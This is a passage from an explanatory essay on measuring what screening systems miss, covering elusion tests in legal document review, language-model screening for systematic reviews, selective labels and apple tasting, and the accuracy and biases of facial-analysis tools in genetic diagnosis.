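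To show that the example has at most ten misses, the auditor must bound elusion at 0.00126, which takes about 3 / 0.00126, or 2,380, checks that find no true cases. The exact number is somewhat lower because the sample is a large part of the pool. That is still more than the 2,070 checks the pipeline already does. The audit would also probably fail. If there really are ten misses, a sample of 2,380 will contain three of them on average, and the auditor could then rule out only totals above about 26. A sample with no true cases is likely only if the true number of misses is much smaller than the limit.

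A team can spread the work over a year by checking 200 rejects a month. The combined result then covers the whole year, so a recent deterioration may not show up in it.

A smaller audit can give a reassuring answer to the wrong question. If 300 sampled rejects are all harmless, elusion is probably below 1%. But 1% of 7,930 is 79 cases. If the pipeline found 90 true cases and missed 79, its sensitivity would be only 53%. The two measures are related by

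sensitivity = 1 − (elusion × number of rejected cases) / number of true cases

The rapid COVID-19 test, for example, had an elusion of 2.7% but missed half of infections, because infection was rare. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, warn lawyers against reading 3% elusion as 97% recall. In one of their examples, 100,000 of a million documents are relevant. The review sets aside 900,000 documents, and 5% of those are relevant, so it misses 45,000 relevant documents and its recall is 55%.

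Another of their examples shows how imprecise a recall estimate can be. About 2% of 500,000 documents are relevant, and a review rejects 491,500. Lawyers check 1,500 of the rejected documents and find ten relevant ones, an elusion of 0.67%. The estimated recall is 67%, with a 95% interval from 41% to 83%. This interval is too narrow because it treats the total of 10,000 relevant documents as known, when that number also comes from a sample.

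Ahmadia and colleagues explain that estimating recall to within five percentage points takes 385 relevant documents, though lawyers often hear only that it takes 385 documents. If 2% of the collection is relevant, a random sample needs about 19,250 documents to include 385 relevant ones. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) traces another popular sample size, 2,399, to estimating elusion to within two percentage points. That number is unrelated to the 2,380 above. In the example with 10,000 cases, a margin of two percentage points would be about 159 cases, more than the total number of true cases.

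### Learning only from accepted cases

Missing outcomes affect training as well as evaluation. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named this problem "selective labels" in 2017. A court predicting which defendants will reoffend before trial, for example, has outcomes only for those judges released. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) notes that such data cannot determine a model's average error over everyone without further assumptions.

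Differences between decision-makers can reveal some of the missing outcomes. If judges receive similar defendants but some release more of them, the lenient judges' records include outcomes for people whom the strict judges would have detained. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes this kind of evaluation. Comparing judges gives no outcomes for people whom every judge detains. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for biased samples often fail with selective labels, even if the data record everything that influenced the decisions. A correction can give more weight to cases with known outcomes, but it cannot do this for a kind of case that has none.

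Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found a case in which models trained on tested patients did worse than chance on untested ones. They trained three models on electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, from patients who had all undergone catheterisation, in which doctors examine the heart's arteries through a thin tube. Among such patients, the models predicted who would need a blocked artery reopened with an AUC between 0.74 and 0.77, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Among patients who had neither catheterisation nor a stress test, the AUC for serious heart problems in the next 30 days was between 0.38 and 0.48, which means that patients with higher scores tended to have fewer problems. The outcomes differ because the untested patients had no diagnosis to compare with, and some of their heart problems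 may have had causes other than a blocked artery.

Schubert and colleagues think this happens because doctors rarely send someone with a normal ECG for catheterisation unless something else worries them, such as symptoms or a blood test. The patients with normal ECGs who are catheterised are therefore unusually likely to be ill. A model given only the ECG may learn that a normal one is a sign of danger, which is false for patients who were not catheterised.

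To test this, they trained models on specific heart conditions in a Chinese data set and applied them to the untested American patients. Models for three kinds of heart attack had an AUC between 0.68 and 0.71. A model for unstable angina, which may leave the ECG normal, had an AUC of 0.31. Among the tenth of patients with its lowest scores, 34.3% had a serious heart problem within 30 days, compared with 5.7% of the tenth with its highest scores. In a simulation, weighting the tested patients by their chance of being tested corrected the reversal when the weights used the true chances, which depended partly on information the model didn't have, but not when the weights were based on the model's input alone.

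Retraining can make a blind spot permanent. Suppose the pipeline in the example receives 10,000 new cases every month, and the ten true cases it misses all have an unusual form of a disease.

1. In the first month the triage model passes the 90 ordinary cases and rejects the ten unusual ones.
2. The check confirms the 90. The records now contain 90 true cases, all ordinary.
3. The team retrains the model on the checked cases, so the new version has no confirmed example of the unusual form. If the team also labels the rejects as harmless, the new version gets ten examples of the unusual form with the wrong label.
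4. The team tests the new version on the confirmed cases. It finds all 90, so the team may conclude that it can safely make the model stricter.
5. The stricter model rejects some borderline cases too. These also disappear from the next month's training data, and the apparent sensitivity is still 100%.

The team can fix this by sending a random sample of rejects to the check. If it samples 10% of them, it does 793 extra checks a month and finds one unusual case a month on average. It counts each one as ten in the training data, so the new model learns from roughly the right mixture of cases. Sampling 1% takes only 79 extra checks a month, but the team would wait ten months on average for its first unusual case. Because the team sets the chance that a reject is checked, it knows the correct weights. Schubert and colleagues' simulation needed these weights, but a hospital would not usually have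 them.

Computer scientists study a simplified version of this problem called apple tasting. A learner looks at apples one at a time, guesses from their appearance which ones are rotten, and finds out whether it was right only if it tastes the apple. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) credits the problem to David Helmbold and colleagues, who wrote about it in 1992, and mentions spam filtering as an application. In the formal version in *Apple Tasting* (2023), the learner predicts 0 or 1 for each item and sees the true label only after predicting 1. When some rule in the class under study labels every item correctly, learning counts as successful if the expected number of mistakes grows more slowly than the number of items, so that the error rate approaches zero.

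*Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) uses one of Helmbold and colleagues' algorithms, which randomly tastes some of the apples it would otherwise leave. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) proves that any class of rules learnable in the easiest standard setting is also learnable with apple-tasting feedback by an algorithm that makes no random choices. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies learners that can choose the order of the items. Random choices still have a practical advantage in a pipeline, because the results of the same checks can be used both to retrain the model and to estimate its misses.

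### Elusion tests in legal document review

Lawyers have more experience sampling rejected cases than most other users of triage. In American civil lawsuits, each side must search its own files and hand over the documents the other side is entitled to see, which are called responsive documents. A large case can involve millions of files, so software selects or ranks them and people read only some. Grossman and Cormack use the term "null set" for the excluded documents, which lawyers presume non-responsive without reading. An elusion test checks a random sample from this set.

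Courts sometimes order a party to sample its null set, the documents its search did not select. In January 2023, the court in *Deal Genius v. O2COOL* (text on FindLaw) ordered Deal Genius to review a sample of its null set, hand over any relevant documents it found, and disclose the sizes of the set and the sample.

Under a common rule called "accept on zero", the review ends if the sample contains no responsive document. Otherwise, the team adds the sample to the training data, continues the review and tests again later. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) points out that repeating the test until it passes biases the result, because the review is more likely to stop after a lucky sample. If 1% of the null set is responsive and each sample has 100 documents, one test has a 37% chance of finding nothing. If further work does not improve the review, the chance of passing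 at least one of three tests is about 75%.

Sampling from the wrong pool can cause a larger error. In 2026 the law firm Redgrave LLP compared two reviews of about 45,000 documents from a public archive. In one, a team of 24 people used software that learned from their decisions and chose which documents to show them next. The other used a generative AI tool, Relativity's aiR for Review. An expert then judged a random sample from the whole collection without seeing either result. By that standard, the team had found 64% of the responsive documents and the AI tool 88%. Elusion, the share of rejected documents that were responsive, was only 3% for the team and 1% for the tool, even though the team had missed more than a third of the responsive documents.

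Cameron writes in *Gen AI TAR* that the team had found 100% according to its own quality check. When a reviewer wrongly marked a document as non-responsive, the team did not hand it over, and the software trained on the wrong label. The usual check of the documents set aside could not detect these mistakes. Cameron notes that the 64% applies to this team and set-up, not to all reviews of this kind.

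ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* explains that an elusion sample often comes only from documents nobody has read, so it leaves out the errors of the people who read the rest. ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, recommends sampling the reviewed documents as well. Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for Relativity, recommend one random sample from the whole collection, judged by people who do not know the earlier decisions. They also say that good versions of the continuously learning software mix some random documents into the reviewers' queue so that early decisions do not hide a whole subject, which is the same remedy as in apple tasting.

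Even the expert used as the standard in the Redgrave comparison was fallible. The expert marked 73 of the 1,000 sampled documents as responsive. The firm then showed the expert the AI tool's reasoning for 151 documents that only the tool had flagged, and the expert changed ten of them to responsive. Cameron calculates that the expert had initially missed at least 10 of 83 responsive documents, or 12%. Nobody tested whether the tool's reasoning could also persuade the expert to change correct decisions, so some of the ten changes may have been mistakes.

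Given these problems, a recall figure reported to a decimal place deserves some suspicion. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) accuses vendors and commentators of grossly exaggerating how accurately samples can measure recall. Having people read every document is also unreliable. Ahmadia and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack in which human reviewers missed between 20% and 75% of the relevant documents.

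### Screening abstracts for systematic reviews

A systematic review tries to find every study on a question, often to decide whether a treatment works. Researchers search databases, read thousands of abstracts and keep perhaps a few dozen studies. A relevant study missed during screening never reaches the final analysis. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* gives 95% recall as the usual benchmark for software that helps with this step.

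Recall is easier to measure here because researchers can test a model on reviews in which people have already screened every abstract. The results vary widely:

- *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* (2026) tested three language models on five reviews. Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had recall between 90% and 100% at the abstract stage, while Qwen 2.5 had recall between 77% and 89%.
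- *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* (2026) tried 515 prompts with open models on four reviews. Average recall was 83.6%.
- *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* (2026) reports recall of 67.5% for one Llama model and 80% for a newer one, and concludes that neither should exclude studies on its own.
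- In *Artificial Intelligence for Evidence Synthesis of Emerging Biologics to Improve Skeletal Health* (2026), GPT-4o kept all 13 studies that people finally included. With only 13 studies, a true recall as low as about 79% would still be compatible with this result.

The vendor Nested Knowledge, in *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, cites a 2025 evaluation of its own software with recall above 90%. The models evaluated are mostly older, and newer ones may do better. Results also depend on the prompt, so a good result in one review does not guarantee one in the next.

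Many teams use software to rank the abstracts instead. People read from the top of the list, and the software updates the ranking as they make decisions. The rejected cases are the abstracts still unread when they stop. In *Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening*, Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues (2026) tested 15 stopping rules on 81 collections of abstracts that people had screened in full.

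A popular rule is to stop after a certain number of irrelevant abstracts in a row. The fixed-number version of this rule found an average of only 34% of the relevant studies across the settings Repke and colleagues tried. Their simulations often reached a plateau where nothing relevant appeared until the software found a new cluster of relevant studies. Most rules ended screening during the plateau. Repke and colleagues suspect that the ranking model kept prioritizing studies similar to those it had already been trained on. Reading a larger random sample at the start, in their case 500 abstracts, seemed to help.

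Another rule uses the random sample to estimate how many relevant studies exist and ends the review once people have found enough of them. With a target of 95% recall, it stopped too early in 51% of the simulations. An example in *When to stop reviewing* (2026) shows why. If five of 100 sampled abstracts are relevant, a collection of 10,000 should contain about 500 relevant ones. But the 95% interval runs from about 160 to 1,130, so a team that stops at 500 may have found fewer than half.

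Only one rule, called CMH, never stopped before reaching its target. It tests the hypothesis that the review has not yet reached the chosen recall, and stops when the data make that hypothesis unlikely enough. With a target of 95%, people who had already reached the target read on average another 34% of the remaining abstracts before the rule stopped. One of the study's authors helped to create CMH, though the data and code are largely public.

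Published reviews often give readers too little information to judge the risk. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* examined 96 reviews in which software excluded records without a human reading them. Of these, 57 stated no stopping rule, and only seven discussed possible biases or limitations of the exclusions.

The main guidance is RAISE (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis). The April 2026 version calls stopping rules "largely overconfident", as quoted in Nested Knowledge's summary. The guidance recommends that teams validate AI screening within each review and state the limitations of ranked screening whenever they use it. Cochrane, which publishes many of the best-known medical reviews, has adopted a joint position with three other organisations. Flemyng (2025) explains that review authors remain responsible for a review's content, methods and findings, whatever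 tools they use.

### Comparing two searches

Capture-recapture estimates the number of misses without sampling the rejects. Ecologists use it to count fish. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later see how many of a second catch have marks. If the first catch has n1 fish, the second has n2, and m fish are in both, the estimated population is

N = n1 × n2 / m

Two searches for bugs or relevant studies can replace the two catches. Suppose one search finds 90 true cases, another finds 80, and 72 are in both. The estimated total is 90 × 80 / 72, or 100. Together the searches have found 98 different cases, so about two remain unfound.

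The formula assumes that a case found by the first search is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. If both searches miss the same difficult cases, the estimate is too low. Suppose there are still 100 true cases, but all 80 from the second search are among the 90 from the first. The estimate is then 90 × 80 / 80, or 90, which implies that the searches found every case, although they missed ten. Two language models with similar training could easily produce this result, because such models often make the same mistakes.

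For the same reason, the confirmatory check cannot serve as the second search. It is applied only to cases the triage model passed, so every case it finds is already in the first catch, and the formula always gives the number of true cases that passed triage. The second search has to include the rejected cases.

A more elaborate version, Chao's estimator, uses the number of cases found by exactly one of several searches and the number found by exactly two. If many cases were found by only one search, there are probably more that no search has found. Repke and colleagues mention the estimator as a possible stopping rule but did not test it, because it needs closer integration with the ranking software. It cannot reveal a group of cases that all the searches are unable to find. A random sample of the rejects can include such a case, because the selection does not depend on any model's output,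 but the person or test that checks the case must still be able to recognise it.

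## Tests on solved cases: facial analysis before genetic testing

Researchers usually test face-analysis tools on solved cases, which are photos of patients who already have a diagnosis. They can then count a tool's misses directly, without sampling rejected cases. But the tests only include people who reached a specialist and received a diagnosis.

### From a photo to a list of syndromes

DeepGestalt, the original algorithm in Face2Gene, is a classifier. *AI-Based Facial Phenotyping Supports a Shared Molecular Axis* (del Rincón, Gil-Salvador and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The software finds landmarks on the face, aligns the photo and cuts it into regions. For each region, a neural network produces a vector (a list of numbers that describes the region) and a score for every syndrome in the training data. DeepGestalt then combines the scores across regions and lists the 30 highest-scoring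 syndromes.

GestaltMatcher compares the new patient with known patients instead. Lesmann, Hustinx and colleagues (2024), in *GestaltMatcher Database*, explain that its developers first train a network to classify the more common syndromes. They then drop the final classification step and keep the 512 numbers that the network computes for each face just before it. GestaltMatcher compares the new patient's vector, a, with the vector b of each patient in a reference collection:

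similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and decreases as the angle between them grows. A syndrome's score is the highest similarity to any patient who has it, so one reference photo is enough to score a syndrome. DeepGestalt needs many photos of each syndrome for training.

Neither tool can suggest a syndrome that is missing from its reference data, so each tool's top-k accuracy depends on which patients a test includes. Suppose a tool covers the syndromes of 80% of a clinic's patients and puts the correct one in its top ten for 90% of those patients. Its top-10 accuracy would be 72% for the whole clinic, but 90% in a test that left out patients with uncovered syndromes.

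### How often the correct syndrome is on the list

When Yaron Gurovich and colleagues introduced DeepGestalt in 2019, it covered about 200 syndromes, and its top ten suggestions included the correct one for 91% of 502 test images. Some early results for single syndromes were even better. *Evaluating Face2Gene as a Tool to Identify Cornelia de Lange Syndrome* reported that the tool included the syndrome in its first five suggestions for 48 of 49 people with a confirmed genetic cause. Cornelia de Lange syndrome has very recognisable facial features, so this result is weak evidence of how well the tool identifies disorders with milder ones.

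Reiter, Pantel and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger comparison in *Validation of 3 Computer-Aided Facial Phenotyping Tools (DeepGestalt, GestaltMatcher, and D-Score)*. They used 4,796 images that the tools had not been trained on. Of these, 4,473 showed patients with one of 486 syndromes, and 323 showed people without a syndrome. They calculated sensitivity only for syndromes that a tool covered and that had at least five images, which left 110 syndromes for DeepGestalt and 103 for GestaltMatcher. Each syndrome counts equally in the averages, however many patients have it.

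| | DeepGestalt | GestaltMatcher |
|---|---|---|
| Different syndromes suggested | 340 | 1,128 |
| Correct syndrome ranked first | 56% | 43% |
| Correct syndrome in the top 10 | 79% | 67% |
| Correct syndrome in the top 30 | 88% | 76% |
| AUC for separating patients from controls | 0.73 | 0.55 |

DeepGestalt is more accurate on the syndromes it covers, but GestaltMatcher covers over three times as many. Suppose GestaltMatcher covered every patient in a clinic and put the correct syndrome in its top ten for 67% of them. DeepGestalt, whose top-10 accuracy is 79% on the syndromes it covers, would do better only if it covered at least 85% of the patients, because 0.85 × 79% is about 67%. In practice, GestaltMatcher is probably less accurate on the extra syndromes, which tend to be very rare. Accuracy also depends heavily on the test images. DeepGestalt's top-10 accuracy was 91% on a smaller set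 of published photos covering 17 syndromes.

Neither tool can return "no syndrome", so a healthy person also gets a list of suggestions. Reiter and colleagues set no cut-off for a positive result and therefore report no overall specificity, but they counted false suggestions. Angelman syndrome appeared in DeepGestalt's top 30 for 83% of the healthy people and in GestaltMatcher's for 84%. The two tools tended to suggest the same syndromes wrongly, with a correlation of 0.91 between their rates of false suggestions. A doctor who finds the same syndrome on both lists therefore does not have two independent pieces of evidence for it.

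Reiter and colleagues also tested D-Score, a newer Face2Gene model that scores how unusual a face looks. It separated patients from controls better than the other two, with an AUC of 0.86. The controls may have made this easier. They came from an earlier study, *Efficiency of Computer-Aided Facial Phenotyping (DeepGestalt)*, in which physicians had checked that nothing in their faces suggested a syndrome. That check removes healthy people with slightly unusual faces, who are most likely to cause false alarms in a clinic.

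### Accuracy by ancestry

The GestaltMatcher Database holds photos of 8,346 patients with 581 disorders. Among the patients with known ancestry, 67% are European, 19% Asian and 7% African. Lesmann and colleagues tested GestaltMatcher on 882 images that they had kept out of training. Top-5 accuracy was 83% for African patients and 75% for Europeans, but these figures are not directly comparable because the European images covered many more disorders, including very rare ones that are harder to identify with the tool.

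When Lesmann and colleagues compared only the six disorders shared by European and African patients, the order reversed, with top-1 accuracy 17 percentage points higher for the Europeans and top-10 accuracy 11 points higher. The gaps between European and Asian patients were smaller, at about 7 and 4 points.

Lesmann and colleagues then tested whether more varied training data would help. They trained one version of the model on about 4,700 images of Europeans. For another version, they replaced a third of these with images of people of other ancestries and kept the mix of disorders the same. Averaged over the ancestry groups, top-1 accuracy rose from 50% to 67% and top-5 accuracy from 70% to 81%. Accuracy for Europeans fell by just under four points on each measure. The gap for most of the other groups therefore came at least partly from the choice of training photos, and developers can reduce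 it.

A South African test gave much lower figures. McDonald, Bruwer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of Face2Gene phenotyping tools in South African children*, analysed photos of 301 children. Of these, 36 had a neurodevelopmental disorder with a confirmed genetic diagnosis, 176 had one without a confirmed diagnosis, and 89 were unaffected. Among the children with a genetic diagnosis, the correct condition was in the top ten suggestions for 34%. For conditions in DeepGestalt's training data, the figure was 61%.

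The difference between 34% and 61% implies that DeepGestalt covered the conditions of only a little over half of the diagnosed children. Missing syndromes therefore explain much but not all of the poor result, because 61% is still well below the 79% that Reiter and colleagues found. The 61% is based on only about 20 children, so the true figure could be considerably higher or lower.

### Sorting variants the laboratory has already found

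The harm from a wrong suggestion depends on when doctors use the photo. The harm is smallest if the laboratory has already sequenced the patient's exome, because the face score then only changes the order in which an analyst looks at the variants (places where the patient's DNA differs from the reference).

*Next-generation phenotyping integrated in a national framework for patients with ultrarare disorders* (Schmidt, Danyel and colleagues, 2024) reports the main test of this use. Ten German university hospitals sequenced the exomes of 1,577 patients and found a genetic diagnosis for 499. Of the 224 patients who had also agreed to facial analysis, 94 got a diagnosis.

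For these 94 patients, Schmidt and colleagues compared several ways of ranking the genes. PEDIA (Prioritization of Exome Data by Image Analysis) combines three scores:

- CADD estimates how damaging a variant is.
- CADA compares the patient's recorded symptoms with those of known disorders.
- GestaltMatcher compares the patient's face with those of known patients.

With CADD alone, the correct gene was in the top ten for 48% of the 94 patients. Adding CADA raised this to 68%, and adding facial analysis raised it to 82%, or about 13 more patients. Facial analysis moved the correct diagnosis up the list in 81 cases. In a later group of 149 patients, 69 of whom got a diagnosis, PEDIA's top-10 accuracy was 83%.

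For about 17 of the first 94 patients, the correct gene was still outside the top ten, though an analyst could find it further down the list. The apparent gain from the photos may be somewhat too large. The patients had agreed to let the hospitals use their face scores to interpret the exomes, so some of the 94 may have a diagnosis only because their faces were easy to match.

Sequencing first can make a weak facial match useful. In *Integration of EpiSign, facial phenotyping, and likelihood ratio interpretation of clinical abnormalities*, the tool FaceMatch found no match for one patient from the face alone. When the researchers limited the search to candidate genes from the exome, *ARID1B* ranked first, although the similarity was only mild. Without the exome results, FaceMatch would not have helped a doctor choose which gene to test.

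A strong face score can also give doctors a reason to doubt a negative result from the genetic test, which serves as the confirmatory check. *Next-generation phenotyping contributing to the identification of a non-coding deletion in KANSL1* describes a girl whose face and symptoms suggested Koolen-de Vries syndrome, although earlier genetic tests had not found a matching cause. Researchers eventually found a small deletion in the gene *KANSL1* that those tests had missed.

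### Choosing a narrower test

A wrong suggestion matters more if a doctor uses it to choose a test of one gene or a small panel. For syndromes that DeepGestalt covers, the figures from Reiter and colleagues imply that testing only for its first suggestion would cover the correct syndrome for 56% of patients on average, and a panel for its first ten suggestions would cover it for 79%.

Medical geneticists have published a series of 17 cases, involving 19 patients, in which DeepGestalt changed their decisions about testing. The series shows that doctors act on the tool's suggestions and sometimes choose a more efficient test as a result. But the cases were included because the tool changed the decision. Determining whether such changes help on balance would also require counting the patients for whom a suggestion led to the wrong test or delayed the right one.

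Some syndromes look too similar for a photo to identify the gene. del Rincón and colleagues studied Schuurs-Hoeijmakers syndrome, which is caused by a variant in *PACS1*. DeepGestalt ranked the syndrome in its top ten for 13 of 14 patients, an excellent result by the usual measure. But when they used Face2Gene to compare these and other *PACS1* patients with patients who had *PACS2* or *WDR37* disorders, it could not reliably tell the groups apart. The AUCs were 0.41 and 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. A gene panel containing only *PACS1* could therefore miss the cause in a patient with a similar face. The study included only 11 *PACS2* patients and ten *WDR37* patients, so a larger one might find differences.

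Current American guidance limits this risk. In *Genetic Evaluation of the Child With Intellectual Disability or Global Developmental Delay*, Rodan, Stoler and colleagues (2025) recommend exome or genome sequencing as the first test in most cases. They still prefer a targeted test when a child's features point to a specific disorder, because that test can be more accurate, cheaper and faster.

Broad sequencing can miss imprinting disorders, which involve chemical marks that control genes. Rodan and colleagues note that each typically requires its own test. Angelman syndrome is one of these disorders, so a face tool that correctly suggested it from a photo could lead a doctor to order a test that an exome cannot replace. But both face tools put Angelman syndrome in the top 30 for more than four in five healthy people, so its presence on the list is very weak evidence that a patient has it.

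A wrong suggestion does much less harm if the doctor orders an exome after a negative panel than if the doctor takes the negative panel as evidence that the patient has no genetic disorder. In the first case, the patient loses time and money but can still get a diagnosis.

### Deciding which children see a geneticist

The risk is greatest when a face score decides who gets a referral or a genetic test, because no later test can correct a mistake. Reiter and colleagues suggest that D-Score could help clinicians with few resources or little experience make this decision.

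D-Score also errs more often for some disorders than for others. Reiter and colleagues compared scores across 17 syndromes and found the highest median for Apert syndrome, which strongly affects the face, and the lowest for Rett syndrome, whose facial features are mild. A paediatrician would probably notice Apert syndrome without software. A referral rule based on D-Score is most likely to exclude children with conditions like Rett syndrome, which are also hard for a doctor to recognise from the face.

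In the South African study, D-Score had a sensitivity of 78% and a specificity of 42% for dysmorphism (unusual facial features), as judged by clinicians. Of the children with low scores, 91% were not dysmorphic, and McDonald and colleagues conclude that the tool is reliable for ruling dysmorphism out. That seems too generous, because about one child in six was dysmorphic by their figures, so calling every child normal would already be right about 84% of the time. In 1,000 such children, D-Score would clear about 390, including 36 of the 165 dysmorphic children, and wrongly flag about 480.

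McDonald and colleagues compared D-Score with clinicians' opinions of the same faces. A child may have a genetic disorder without an unusual face, so even these figures do not measure missed genetic disorders.

In *Next generation phenotyping in Nigerian children with Cornelia de Lange syndrome*, researchers ran GestaltMatcher on photos of people with unusual facial features and sequenced the exomes of those with high similarity scores. Two patients whose top match was Cornelia de Lange syndrome had variants in *NIPBL*, a gene known to cause it. Choosing patients this way helps when a hospital can afford only a few exomes. The researchers suggest setting thresholds that give a high diagnostic yield, the share of sequenced patients who get a diagnosis. But a very strict threshold could produce a high yield and still exclude most patients with a genetic disorder. If GestaltMatcher gives lower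 scores to African patients because its reference photos are mostly European, the same threshold would exclude more of them.

The German study produced YieldPred, another tool that could serve this purpose. It uses a patient's symptoms to predict whether an exome will give a diagnosis, and its AUC was 0.67 on patients whose data were not used to build it. Schmidt and colleagues suggest using it to manage expectations, which is harmless if the patient gets the exome anyway. With an AUC of 0.67, a hospital that used it to ration exomes would turn away many patients who could have had a diagnosis.

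### A face score as evidence about a variant

A face score can also become part of the confirmatory check itself. Sequencing finds millions of variants in every person, and laboratories must decide which one, if any, causes the disease. They sort variants into five classes from benign to pathogenic, with "uncertain significance" in the middle. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) and a partner organisation list the kinds of evidence that count for sorting them. One of these, PP4, applies when a patient's symptoms or family history are highly specific for a disease with a single genetic cause.

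Doctors usually judge this by eye, and laboratories apply PP4 inconsistently. Lesmann, Klinkhammer and Krawitz (2023), in *The future role of facial image analysis in ACMG classification guidelines*, propose using GestaltMatcher to put a number on the facial match. Their method treats the score like any other test result:

odds after the score = odds before the score × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

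In the version of the rules they use, a ratio of 2.08 counts as supporting evidence, 4.3 as moderate, 18.7 as strong and 350 as very strong. Suppose a variant starts with a 10% chance of being the cause, or odds of 1 to 9. One piece of moderate evidence raises this to 32%. Adding a face score would then raise it to 67% if the score counts as moderate, or to 90%, the usual threshold for "likely pathogenic", if it counts as strong.

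For Cornelia de Lange syndrome, 32 of 36 patients scored above the threshold that Lesmann, Klinkhammer and Krawitz had chosen on other patients. None of the 36 comparison patients with other syndromes appears to have scored above it. Having no false alarms would make the ratio infinite, so the calculation seems to add an imaginary one, which gives a ratio of about 33, or strong evidence. But even with no false alarms among 36 patients, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 8%. The ratio would then be about 11, which is only moderate evidence and not enough to make the variant likely pathogenic. The ratio of 2.5 for Smith-Magenis syndrome is based on four patients and four comparison patients.

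*Leveraging Next-Generation Phenotyping in Dysmorphology to Support Variant Interpretation in Mowat-Wilson Syndrome* (Hsieh, Todd and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to a four-year-old with suspected Mowat-Wilson syndrome. The child had a new variant, carried by neither parent, in *ZEB2*, the gene responsible for the syndrome. GestaltMatcher ranked Mowat-Wilson syndrome first. Three of the child's four photos met the threshold for moderate evidence, and the fourth met the threshold for supporting evidence. PEDIA ranked *ZEB2* first, though that step used simulated exome data.

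An earlier version of the paper, *Leveraging next-generation phenotyping for ACMG classification from VUS to likely pathogenic*, reported that these findings moved the variant from uncertain significance to likely pathogenic. The abstract of the published version no longer mentions a reclassification.

The four photos show one face, so a laboratory can count them as only one piece of evidence. Multiplying their ratios as if the photos were independent would give about 165, far above the level for strong evidence. Choosing the best photo would also exaggerate the evidence, unless the laboratory had also chosen the best photos when setting its thresholds.

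### When the evidence counts twice

Combining evidence from a face with a DNA result is legitimate in principle. A doctor who wants to know whether a child has Mowat-Wilson syndrome should use all the evidence, and a face typical of the syndrome makes a *ZEB2* variant more likely to be the cause. British guidelines already let a team of specialists treat a close match between symptoms and gene as moderate evidence for some disorders, including Cornelia de Lange syndrome. A measured score could make such judgements more consistent.

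The mistake is to count the face score as evidence twice. Suppose 100 children have an uncertain variant in the gene for a syndrome, and the variant is the cause in ten of them. Nine of those ten have a high face score, as do nine of the other 90, which gives a likelihood ratio of 9. The variant is the cause in half of the 18 children with high scores, so a high score correctly raises the probability from 10% to 50%.

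Now suppose doctors order the gene test only for children with high scores. The laboratory sees the same 18 children and learns from experience that half of these variants are the cause. If it starts from this 50% and adds the face score as evidence, it multiplies odds of 1 to 1 by 9 and gets 90%. The true figure is still 50%, because every child the laboratory sees has a high score, so the score no longer helps distinguish variants that are the cause from those that are not. Starting from a fixed probability avoids the error only if that probability describes children whom doctors did not choose by their faces.

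Lesmann, Klinkhammer and Krawitz compared each syndrome with randomly chosen patients who had other syndromes. In practice, children suspected of having Cornelia de Lange syndrome often resemble patients with it. False alarms would probably be more common among such children who don't have it, so the likelihood ratio would be lower.

Symptom lists can also repeat what the photo shows, because doctors may record a wide mouth or a thin upper lip as a symptom. A score based on those symptoms then partly measures the same facial features as GestaltMatcher. Counting the same features twice may only move a gene too far up a ranking, but in a classification it can produce a false diagnosis.

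GestaltMatcher's website offers the score both for ranking variants and as PP4 evidence. If a laboratory uses it for both, a misleading resemblance can first bring a harmless variant to the analyst's attention and then help to classify it as harmful, so both stages make the same error. The laboratory's report may still be the best available judgement, but it is no longer an independent check on the facial analysis.

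The separation is not always clear even without software. Under the criteria in GeneReviews, a reference work on genetic disorders, doctors can diagnose Mowat-Wilson syndrome from the classic face together with developmental delay or intellectual disability, from a genetic finding, or from both. If the face was the reason an uncertain variant was reclassified as pathogenic, meeting both criteria is weaker confirmation than it seems.

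Evidence from sources other than the face can restore some of the check's independence from the face score. The German hospitals used patterns of chemical marks on DNA to examine new variants in four patients, and found that three were pathogenic and one was probably benign. This kind of test can reveal an error in the face score that a second photo of the same child would likely repeat.

### The patients missing from the tests

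Relying on faces to classify variants could also make facial analysis look more accurate in future tests than it is. *Identification of a de novo missense variant in the N-terminal zinc-finger domain* describes a three-year-old boy whose face differed from that of classic Mowat-Wilson syndrome. His doctors found a new *ZEB2* variant by exome sequencing. His photo would have given them little reason to test *ZEB2*, and PP4 would have added little support for the variant. If laboratories more readily confirm variants in children with typical faces, children like this boy will more often remain unsolved and so be missing from the test sets.

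Existing test sets leave out most of the patients who have had a genetic investigation. Exome sequencing gave no diagnosis for 1,078 of the 1,577 German patients. Of the 224 who had facial analysis, only the 94 with a diagnosis count toward PEDIA's 82%. The correct gene's rank is unknown for the other 130, who may not have a genetic disorder at all. In South Africa, 176 of the 212 children with neurodevelopmental disorders had no confirmed genetic diagnosis, so the accuracy figures for syndromes could not include them.

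This is a form of verification bias, and it probably makes the tools look too accurate, because a face typical of the condition makes a case easier to solve. Some of the patients in Reiter and colleagues' comparison had only a clinical diagnosis, which a doctor may have based partly on the face. If so, the test partly measures whether the software agrees with a doctor who looked at the same features. In addition, only about 39% of the genetic conditions in a database that Lesmann, Klinkhammer and Krawitz searched included a facial abnormality.

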